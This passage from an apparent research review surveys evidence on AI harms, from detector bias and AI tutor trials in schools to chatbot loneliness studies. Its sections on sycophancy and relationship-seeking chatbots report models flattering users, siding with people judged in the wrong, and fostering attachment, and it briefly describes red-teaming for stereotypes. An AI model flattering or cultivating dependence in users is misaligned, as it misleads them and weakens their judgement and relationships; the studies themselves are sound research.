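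Reporting on environmental costs has also declined. Models released in the third quarter of 2022 scored an average of 2.25, compared with 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. These averages cover only four and eleven models, respectively, but scores stayed low throughout 2025. Several companies used to report these figures, so reporting them is evidently possible.

The decline on bias is less steady. The average fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. Following individual companies over time gives better evidence of a decline. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the most recent one in the study.

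The interviews suggest that companies chose to say less about bias and the environment. One employee said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content receives more attention because an offensive answer can embarrass the customer who bought the product. One interviewee said that firms often evaluate such issues only if doing so helps to sell the product or affects business measures, or "if regulation forces us".

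These scores measure how much detail a report contains, and Reuel and colleagues did not judge the quality of the evaluations. A company could receive a 3 for describing a useless test of bias at length, or a 0 if it ran an excellent test and kept the results private. They also chose only topics that can be assessed without knowing where a model will be used, arguing that developers of general models often don't know this. The housing office would therefore still have to find out for itself what happens to flagged files, even if a report had a perfect score.

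### What specialists expect

Incident records and developers' reports provide little information about future harms, so researchers have also asked specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a *Delphi study* of 272 experts, a method in which people give anonymous estimates, read each other's estimates and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years.

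The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carry on as they are. When they assumed instead that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

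The percentages are less reliable than they may seem. "Catastrophe" could mean either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, which is a much lower threshold. People who agree to take part in a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and respondents rated the risks they specialise in. The study also cites research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes far higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. The order of the five risks rated most severe means little, because their average scores all fell between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

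Still, the results are a useful contrast with the incident records. Inequality, environmental damage and the concentration of power seldom happen on a particular day, so a database built from news reports could contain almost no cases of them even if the experts are right. The experts may also underrate slow harms because, according to the study, its severity levels may be easier to imagine for an attack than for a gradual change in the economy.

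Overreliance on AI is a possible example. It ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but only twentieth when those with relevant expertise rated severity. The study suggests that some experts may be reacting to prominent risks outside their own fields, or considering things the severity scale does not capture. Rao and colleagues also found that researchers gave overreliance much more attention than developers did.

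### What the public notices

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues asked 960 people in the United States about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. Each person read one of 24 short scenarios, which together covered 12 ways such systems fail. Some people read only how someone was using Waso, then said what could go wrong. Others also read what did go wrong and judged how likely it was in real life. In one scenario, a user asks for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy, and Waso suggests one that contains nuts. In another, a student researching the news receives long passages from a paywalled article.

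People were widely aware of failures that appear in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, including in how a developer collects and uses data. Someone can therefore be good at using a chatbot without knowing much about how its developer made it.

The participants were probably better informed about AI than most Americans: 85 percent of them had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 percent of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey that Li and colleagues cite. Many of the scenarios came from incident databases and carry over some of their bias. The team left out the resources that AI consumes because this rarely shows up in a single conversation, so participants had little chance to show whether they worry about electricity or water.

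Experts and the public agree on at least one danger, false information. Experts rated it among the five most severe risks, and invented facts were among the failures that the public recognised best. Otherwise, the two groups seem to focus on different risks. The experts gave high ratings to competition between developers and the concentration of power, neither of which a user can see on a screen. But the two studies asked different questions, so they can't show how the public would rank the experts' 24 risks.

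The two groups also seem to differ over who should act. Experts gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable but at most moderately responsible. One expert warned that giving responsibility to affected people "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". Many members of the public also wanted government and industry to act, but with help from users and the public.

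Part of this difference may come from how the questions were asked. The experts rated each group on a scale, using a definition of responsibility that included having the skills and resources to act, while the public answered in their own words. But Li and colleagues describe an earlier survey of American adults with a similar result, in which participants gave significantly more responsibility to governments and individuals than to companies.

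The public's answer would require a lot from people who often don't know that an AI system is involved. An applicant at the housing office, for example, can't check a flag the way a user can check a recipe for nuts. Neither study set out to recruit people already harmed by an AI system, though such people may be best placed to say what they could have done about the harm.

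## What teachers and classroom studies find

Teachers watch the same pupils use a tool for months, so they can notice harms that neither its developer nor a news report would record. Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) describes a study by the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. Brookings interviewed pupils, parents, teachers and technology experts in 50 countries and reviewed hundreds of research articles. It concluded that the risks of using generative AI to educate children currently outweigh the benefits, and called the damage so far "daunting" but "fixable".

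Researchers can test the specific fears behind this broad verdict, though no single study could test the verdict itself. Teachers and pupils worry that software will accuse honest pupils of cheating, that pupils will stop learning to think for themselves, that AI will come between pupils and their teachers, and that formulas will decide grades. The evidence on learning is the strongest, because researchers can randomly assign a tool to some classes and not others.

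### Honest pupils accused of cheating

An AI detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. One clue is *perplexity*, which measures how unpredictable the text's words are to a language model. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their writing has low perplexity. But writing by people working in a second language often has low perplexity too, because they have fewer words to choose from.

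Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays but wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), adds that all seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays, so a teacher who checked a suspicious result with a second detector might have got the same mistake.

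The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the detectors flagged far fewer of them. They also had it write college application essays and then rework them in more literary language, which cut detection rates from as high as 100 percent to at most 13 percent. AI editing could therefore have helped both honest learners of English and cheats avoid suspicion.

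These detectors date from early 2023, and the two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, since one came from an English test and the other from American schoolchildren. The 61 percent figure is therefore not a guide to the detectors that schools buy today. Even a much lower error rate would matter, though. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of honest essays and a pupil hands in 30 a year, the pupil has a 26 percent chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a pupil with a plain style writes that way in every essay. False accusations would then fall repeatedly on a smaller group of pupils.

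More recent evidence covers how schools use detectors rather than how often they are wrong. In *Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) report surveys by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group. They conclude that detectors play a growing role in schools, although teachers did not report significant increases in punishments for forbidden use of AI. About 71 percent of teachers said that pupils' use of AI meant more work to tell whether an assignment was a pupil's own.

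Teachers' reports are a poor way to count false accusations, since a teacher who wrongly punishes a pupil will remember the case as proven cheating. Soumil Goyal, a pupil in Houston, told Education Week (2024) that it would be "a tough scenario" to face a teacher who was completely certain about something the pupil had not done. Like the people who received Robodebt letters, a pupil in that position has to disprove a machine's result, and it is hard to prove that one wrote an essay unaided.

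### Better practice, worse exams

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested whether pupils who practise with AI learn less. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023.

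*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the two parts of each session. Pupils first solved practice problems using their notes and textbook, then took an exam with no help. During practice, one randomly chosen group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but with teachers' input and instructions designed to protect learning. A control group had no AI.

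Practice marks were 48 percent higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127 percent higher with GPT Tutor. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had never had AI. The GPT Tutor group largely avoided this loss, but its gain in practice did not lead to a similar gain in the exam. A school that looked only at practice marks would have judged both tools very successful.

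Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". Their result shows that these pupils learned less from the sessions, but it doesn't show that they lost skills they already had, and four sessions are too few to show what happens over years of schooling. The think tank FutureEd presents a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that pupils let AI do their thinking, though Bastani and colleagues' Turkish trial is a prominent part of that evidence.

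AI tutors can now teach well. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, a postgraduate admissions exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. But results have varied widely across trials in ordinary schools and universities.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Tests have different scales, so researchers usually report effects in *standard deviations*, which measure how far scores are spread around the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 marks, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations is about 4 marks, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of 60 percent of it.

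Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of about that size from a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. Google asked half the teachers to use the Guided Learning mode of its Gemini chatbot in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Pupils in these classrooms gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate.

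Google equates the gain over eight weeks to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of normal progress in low- and middle-income countries. The figure is high partly because pupils in those countries typically learn little in a year. Google was testing its own product, although it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside firm to write and run the maths tests.

Weaker pupils gained much less. The benefit shrank by about 0.195 for each standard deviation a pupil started below average, so a pupil who started one standard deviation behind would have gained about 0.06. Google acknowledges that new classroom technology often widens such gaps and that better models alone won't close them.

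*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), which followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years, found more modest results. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended daily catch-up sessions. In randomly chosen year groups, they spent these sessions practising on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints instead of answers. Pupils in the other year groups had their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and maths software without an AI tutor. Pupils with Khanmigo gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or about one mark on the imaginary test.

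AI may have contributed little even to that gain, since earlier research would predict a similar one from Khan Academy practice without a tutor. Although 96 percent of pupils tried Khanmigo, the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and consulted it in just 17 percent of sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

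Khan Academy's founder, Khan, prefers a higher figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for pupils who actively took part for a full year. This is a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect on pupils who stay in it, but it measures the practice and the tutor together, so it is not evidence that the tutor helped.

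The most worrying result came from a University of Maryland study of 2,379 students and 30 instructors, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026). Half the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI tutor to their course websites. In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the tutor. Recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions and quizzes, was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

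On a bell curve, a fall of 0.37 standard deviations would take a student from the middle of the class to the 36th percentile. The loss was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university. But a conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a loss across all courses of 0.29 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

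### Why the results differ

Only about 15 percent of the Maryland students with access to the tutor ever used it, and about 40 percent of those used it only once. The education professor Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, considers this odd feature more important than the headline result. If the tutor had harmed only its users, they would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to move a middling student to the bottom 1 percent of the class, which is not believable.

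Students may have taken the tutor's presence as permission to use other chatbots, which the researchers could not observe. Liu and colleagues say that readers should take the wider availability of AI into account. The result could also be due to chance, since with 15 instructors on each side, a few strict markers could shift the averages. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutors damage learning, and better evidence that putting one on a course website does little good, at least in the form these students had. By the end of term, only two instructors had the software in the mode that guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it.

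Students can use the same software as a tutor in one classroom and just to get answers, or not at all, in another. In Maryland, about 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions. In Sierra Leone, pupils seldom focused on getting direct answers, and 69 percent of those in Gemini classrooms used it for at least the planned 12 hours. They had less choice about using it because a teacher had built the lesson around it.

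The results also depend on the comparison groups. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the comparison classrooms continued with standard lessons. Tennessee's control group already had catch-up sessions and, in many cases, maths software, so an AI tutor had less to add. The Sierra Leone trial introduced computers, pair work and a new kind of lesson along with the AI, so it can't show how much of the gain came from each. Google itself credits the combination and calls the teachers' contribution essential.

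A larger university trial offers some support for this explanation. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to design AI activities for their own classes and gave them technical help. Some instructors built simulated clients for students to interview, and others built coaches that asked questions before explaining anything. The researchers randomly assigned the classes, with 7,200 students in all, to start immediately or wait a term. In exams without AI, the classes that started immediately gained 0.32 standard deviations relative to the others, after adjusting for results in earlier years.

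| Trial | How AI entered the course | How much students used it | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone schools | Teachers built lessons around it | 69 percent reached 12 hours in eight weeks | +0.26 |
| Tennessee schools | Pupils could ask for help during required practice | The typical pupil wrote to it on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| University of Maryland | It was available on the course website | About 15 percent ever used it | −0.37 in final grades |
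| 19 universities | Instructors designed activities for their classes | Use varied widely | +0.32 |

Li and colleagues argue that earlier trials went wrong by imposing one tool on everyone. That can't fully explain the problem, because Maryland's instructors could also choose the tutor's materials and mode, and most didn't change the mode. Help and encouragement may matter as much as freedom to choose. The researchers also dropped classes whose teacher, syllabus or assessments changed significantly during the study, which could have made the two groups less alike. The trial was too small to show which designs worked best.

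Getting pupils to use a tool more is not enough either. *One Click Away* cites trials of an AI reading programme in American elementary schools, in which adults who encouraged the children raised use but not achievement. *Access is Not Enough* (2026), a report on two such trials, found that nearly half of the children without this encouragement never opened the programme, despite having time set aside for it. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, an experiment with more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district, those with AI help answered more accurately but got through fewer questions. Teachers would have to weigh that loss of practice against better feedback.

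Giving teachers control may help even without elaborate lesson plans. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study by Liu, of a maths tutor called Goblins that spoke to Arizona pupils through a cartoon version of their teacher. Teachers chose the problems, and half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two a week. Those pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used the tutor less or not at all. But the study didn't assign pupils to the tutor at random, so the keener pupils may have practised more.

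### Pupils and their teachers

Half of the pupils surveyed by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. The share was 56 percent among pupils who reported many uses of AI at school and 46 percent among those who reported few or none. Around half of the pupils and parents thought that a teacher who uses AI in class is not really doing the job. The press release *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools* reports nationally representative samples of 806 teachers, 1,018 parents and 1,030 pupils in the last four years of school.

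In a Gallup survey, 59 percent of American school educators had used AI tools in the past year. Of those users, 64 percent said the tools gave them more time for the parts of the job that matter most to them (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*).

Both groups could be right. A teacher may save an hour on worksheets and spend it with pupils, but the pupils may still notice that the worksheets have become dull. A randomised trial in a chain of private schools in Turkey found signs of this problem. The trial followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in spring 2025, according to FutureEd. Pupils found AI-assisted classes less interesting, enjoyable and important, and felt less motivated to learn (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). Alp Sungu, who led the experiment, suspects that teachers were letting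 AI produce their materials instead of using it to improve their own.

Surveys alone can't establish such effects. Pupils who already feel distant from their teachers may notice AI more, and overcrowded schools may have both more AI and weaker relationships. In the CDT survey, 71 percent of teachers, 72 percent of parents and 64 percent of pupils worried that AI weakens important academic skills, but the survey didn't measure those skills. It is more useful for showing assessors what to examine, including the use of chatbots as companions, which 42 percent of pupils said they or a friend had tried.

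People can also like a tool that changes little. In the 19-university trial, students who said the AI had improved their educational experience outnumbered those who said it had made it worse by 16 to 1. Yet official course evaluations showed no detectable rise in satisfaction compared with classes that had to wait for the AI. Only 2,019 of the 4,898 students who received the survey answered it, and those who disliked or ignored the AI may have been less likely to respond.

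Records of what students do are more informative, though they need careful reading. In Maryland, students who used the tutor were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions about the course. Some instructors in the 19-university trial also received fewer emails and visits. A count of emails can't show which kinds of questions students stopped asking. Fewer questions about deadlines would benefit both students and instructors, but fewer of the questions that help an instructor discover that a student is lost would be harmful.

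### England's exam formula

Forty-five percent of teachers in the CDT survey said they had used AI for grading. A teacher who does this can still read the essay and change the mark. England's experience in 2020 shows what can happen when a formula overrules the teacher, although that formula did not use machine learning and pupils had sat no exams.

The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. But teachers tend to be generous. In A-levels, the exams that decide university places, their estimates would have raised the share of grades at A or above from about 25 percent to about 38 percent. Ofqual therefore relied on a formula for most subject groups of reasonable size. It took the school's results in that subject over the previous three years, adjusted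 them for how well that year's pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order.

Suppose 20 pupils took physics at a school where, in those three years, nobody had received the top grade in the subject and one pupil in twenty had failed. If the new class had done about as well in earlier exams as the previous classes, no pupil could get the top grade, however gifted. The pupil ranked last would fail, even if the teacher was sure that everyone would pass.

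The formula was designed to reproduce roughly the usual spread of A-level grades, so a normal national total, with about 28 percent at grade A or above, didn't show that the right pupils had received the right grades. Pupils and teachers could see which grades were wrong. When the results came out on 13 August, almost 40 percent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Very small groups kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools, where small classes are more common.

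Pupils protested, and four days later the government gave them the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's. But top grades jumped, universities had to find room for more students than they had planned, and pupils with cautious teachers lost out to those with generous ones. Ofqual had a real problem that trusting every teacher's estimate did not solve. Still, a physics teacher could have shown what was wrong with the formula by following one outstanding pupil through the calculation, and Ofqual did not publish the full details until the day the results came out.

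## Experiments and surveys on people who use AI

Researchers can't learn from a chatbot's answers whether it makes people lonelier, because that harm is a change in the person. The fault in Ofqual's formula was different, because they could find it by checking a calculation.

Developers mostly test models with *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions that a program can mark. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks capture a system's first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or offensive, but miss second-order effects, which depend on what people do with the answers over time. Emotional dependence and misplaced trust are second-order effects. Developers can use a benchmark to measure how often a model flatters its users, but researchers have to study the users to learn whether the flattery harms them.

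The best tool for this is a randomised trial, which the classroom studies of AI tutors also used. Researchers measure, for example, how lonely their volunteers are, randomly assign each one a version of a chatbot, and measure again some weeks later. Random assignment spreads lonely people and heavy phone users roughly evenly across the groups, so if the groups then differ by more than luck would explain, the chatbot is probably the cause.

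A trial's comparison group can use a different chatbot or none. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to do an activity without a chatbot. This choice matters because a trial can show only the effect of whatever differs between its groups.

### What a survey of 16,000 young people leaves open

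In November 2026, the polling company Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

A higher rate of loneliness among young people who use AI companions does not show that the companions cause it, because lonely people may be more likely to try one. Suppose that companions have no effect on loneliness, and that 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely. Half of the lonely ones try a companion, as do a quarter of the other 700. Of the 325 users, 150 (46 percent) are lonely, compared with 150 (22 percent) of the 675 who never tried one.

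A third factor could also produce the link, such as a move to a new town that leaves a teenager lonely and with more time for chatbots. Gallup's researchers say their findings "cannot determine whether young people turn to AI because they feel lonely". Researchers can statistically remove the influence of things a survey measured, such as age or country, but not of things it didn't measure.

The survey is better evidence against the idea that AI companions are mainly for people without friends. About 93 percent of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33 percent used an AI companion. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, nearly four in five users would still have had a close friend in person. The survey also covers teenagers and many countries, whereas the main trials so far have mostly studied British and American adults.

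### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. One version used text, one spoke in a neutral voice, and one spoke in a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Some people could talk about anything. Others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as discussing how historical events had shaped technology.

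The differences between conditions were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used the neutral voice finished 0.04 points lower than people who used text, and people who used the engaging voice finished 0.03 points lower. Personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier than open-ended ones, but 0.06 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Even these comparisons are less reliable than they look, because they adjust for how long people chatted each day, which the version of the chatbot affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text averaged 4.4. Someone who chats for six minutes by text may be a keener user than someone who chats that long with the engaging voice. Adjusting for time can therefore undo some of the balance that random assignment created.

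People who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. Although the trial was randomised, the researchers did not assign anyone to chat for longer, so this result, like Gallup's survey, cannot show that longer use caused these differences. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week, for example, would have had more reason both to feel lonely and to keep chatting.

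The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did the time people spent with others, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours, because participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

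### Liking it less and wanting it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's *relationship-seeking* behaviour and measured the result. This behaviour includes joking, claiming to have feelings, sharing confidences and showing an interest in the user. The researchers trained a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that they could add to the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to strengthen the behaviour or subtract to weaken it. This let them vary it in five steps, from cold and formal to extremely friendly.

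The main trial had 2,028 participants, chosen to represent British adults. They talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional and personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

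People rated their conversations on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. They never rated the friendly versions as more helpful than the cold ones.

The results for attachment were different. Over the month, people with friendly versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this gap grew. By the end, they were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern from addiction research, in which a person likes something less and less but wants it more and more.

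Wanting rose and liking fell in 23 percent of participants. That figure includes people who had the cold versions, and anyone's ratings vary from week to week, so it doesn't measure how many people friendly chatbots made dependent. The difference between groups is a better guide. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who received a friendly version instead of a cold one, a difference of around 4 percentage points. Among people who had a friendly version and also discussed emotional matters, it was one more in every 11, compared with people who had neither.

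The pattern is also much milder than addiction. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and many people are sorry when something ends. Because people may misjudge their own feelings, the researchers let participants say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time. Forty-four percent did so, but on average they were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the friendly versions than to the cold ones.

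The friendly versions brought no measurable benefit to people's emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which is narrow enough to rule out a large average effect, good or bad. A few people could still have been seriously harmed, and the researchers cite lawsuits over the deaths of young users as a reason to study vulnerable groups separately.

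People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the political conversations helped and the emotional ones had no effect. This is tentative, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or the short study.

The effects on attachment peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness, and the friendliest version put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model scored a little over halfway between the unaltered Llama and the dose with the strongest effects.

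### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is in 11 models. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did.

One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. The forum's members may have their own biases, but the researchers report that the result held when they used other people's judgements as the standard.

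They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic chatbot or one that did not endorse their actions.

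After the live chats, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25 percent. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a fall of 10 percent. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery.

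People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it. Many described the chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from AI made them trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much. Labelling AI advice may therefore offer little protection.

The experiments compared flattery with criticism, not with a neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers explain that they left out neutral replies because participants often took them as approval. In the real conflicts, the chatbot had heard only one side, so a critical version could have persuaded some people to apologise to someone who had wronged them. The experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they made up with anyone.

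Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran benchmarks and experiments on the same chatbots. They used different instructions to make objective, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic versions of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. A fourth version had no special instructions. The table gives benchmark results for three of the four versions. The last column shows how often each version answered correctly while a simulated user kept arguing for another answer.

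| Version of the chatbot | Agreed with the user's stated view | Correct answers under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

In one experiment, 200 people each discussed three political questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions. In the other, 198 people received feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. But which version they used had no detectable effect on how often they changed their opinions or on the quality of their final emails.

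This seems to conflict with the results on personal quarrels, and with an experiment by Rathje and colleagues, cited by Naveed and Fain, in which political conversations with sycophantic AI made people's views more extreme and more certain. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people for each version, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. People may also be easier to persuade about a recent personal quarrel than about a political question they have heard debated for years.

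The studies all found that people do not reward a chatbot for disagreeing with them. This is a problem for developers, who train models partly on users' ratings. According to Cheng and colleagues, such training has probably already pushed models towards sycophancy, and market forces alone are unlikely to correct it. They suggest that regulators could require companies to measure sycophancy before releasing a model.

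### Testing for cultural harms

A trial can measure only the effects its designers thought to look for, and they may miss harms such as insults they don't recognise from another culture. One way to find such harms is *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming challenge for people from nine Asian countries. The participants, who included specialists in languages, sociology and cultural studies, tested four language models in English and in their own languages. They elicited stereotypes, such as those about gender, religion and where people come from, in both English and regional languages. A test written only in English would have missed the stereotypes in regional languages. It might also have left out relevant questions, since an American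 tester, for example, may not know which province's people are the target of jokes about dishonesty.

Participants in such a challenge are trying to make the model fail, so their success rate does not measure how often ordinary users encounter the same stereotypes. Schwartz and colleagues, several of whom work at Humane Intelligence, recommend following red-teaming with *field testing*, which means observing regular use to find out how widespread a failure is. Local experts are useful at both stages because counting insults requires recognising them.

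### Why researchers seldom study people

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 32 worked in technical research, 26 in sociotechnical research, 25 in governance and 10 in normative fields such as ethics. Respondents rated how often they used various methods of studying people, from laboratory experiments to fieldwork, and how much they would like to use them. In every discipline, they valued these methods more than they practised them.

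The survey also asked how useful studies of people would be for investigating four risks, compared with methods such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers favoured studies of people by 0.32 points less than sociotechnical researchers did. For a serious present risk, such as biased decisions, technical researchers still preferred studies of people to the other methods by an estimated margin of about 0.4 points. For a serious future risk, such as human extinction, they had almost no preference.

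Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, with an average rating of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of funding followed at 2.3 and difficulty finding participants at 1.8. One technical researcher designed a $300,000 study of people using AI, then lost the grant that was to pay for it. Another interviewee put the cost of a typical computational paper at less than $1,000.

Career worries were rated low on average but mattered a great deal to some. A theoretical researcher avoided studies of people, fearing that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". A doctoral student whose supervisor cared mainly about benchmarks planned to "shoehorn in" other questions while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research.

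The findings probably overstate the field's support for research on human subjects. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through an interdisciplinary conference, and people who dislike such research had less reason to volunteer for an interview about it. Survey respondents could also say they would like to do more fieldwork without committing to any.

Some interviewees had good reasons for caution. A technical researcher doubted that crowdworkers or students, who are easy to recruit, could represent the people a study is about. The sharpest criticism of existing trials came from outside the technical group. A governance specialist called trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed", and a normative researcher questioned how studies measure trust in AI. Benchmarks also have these problems of construct validity. One technical researcher complained of an "obsession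 with a single metric" that someone had made up.

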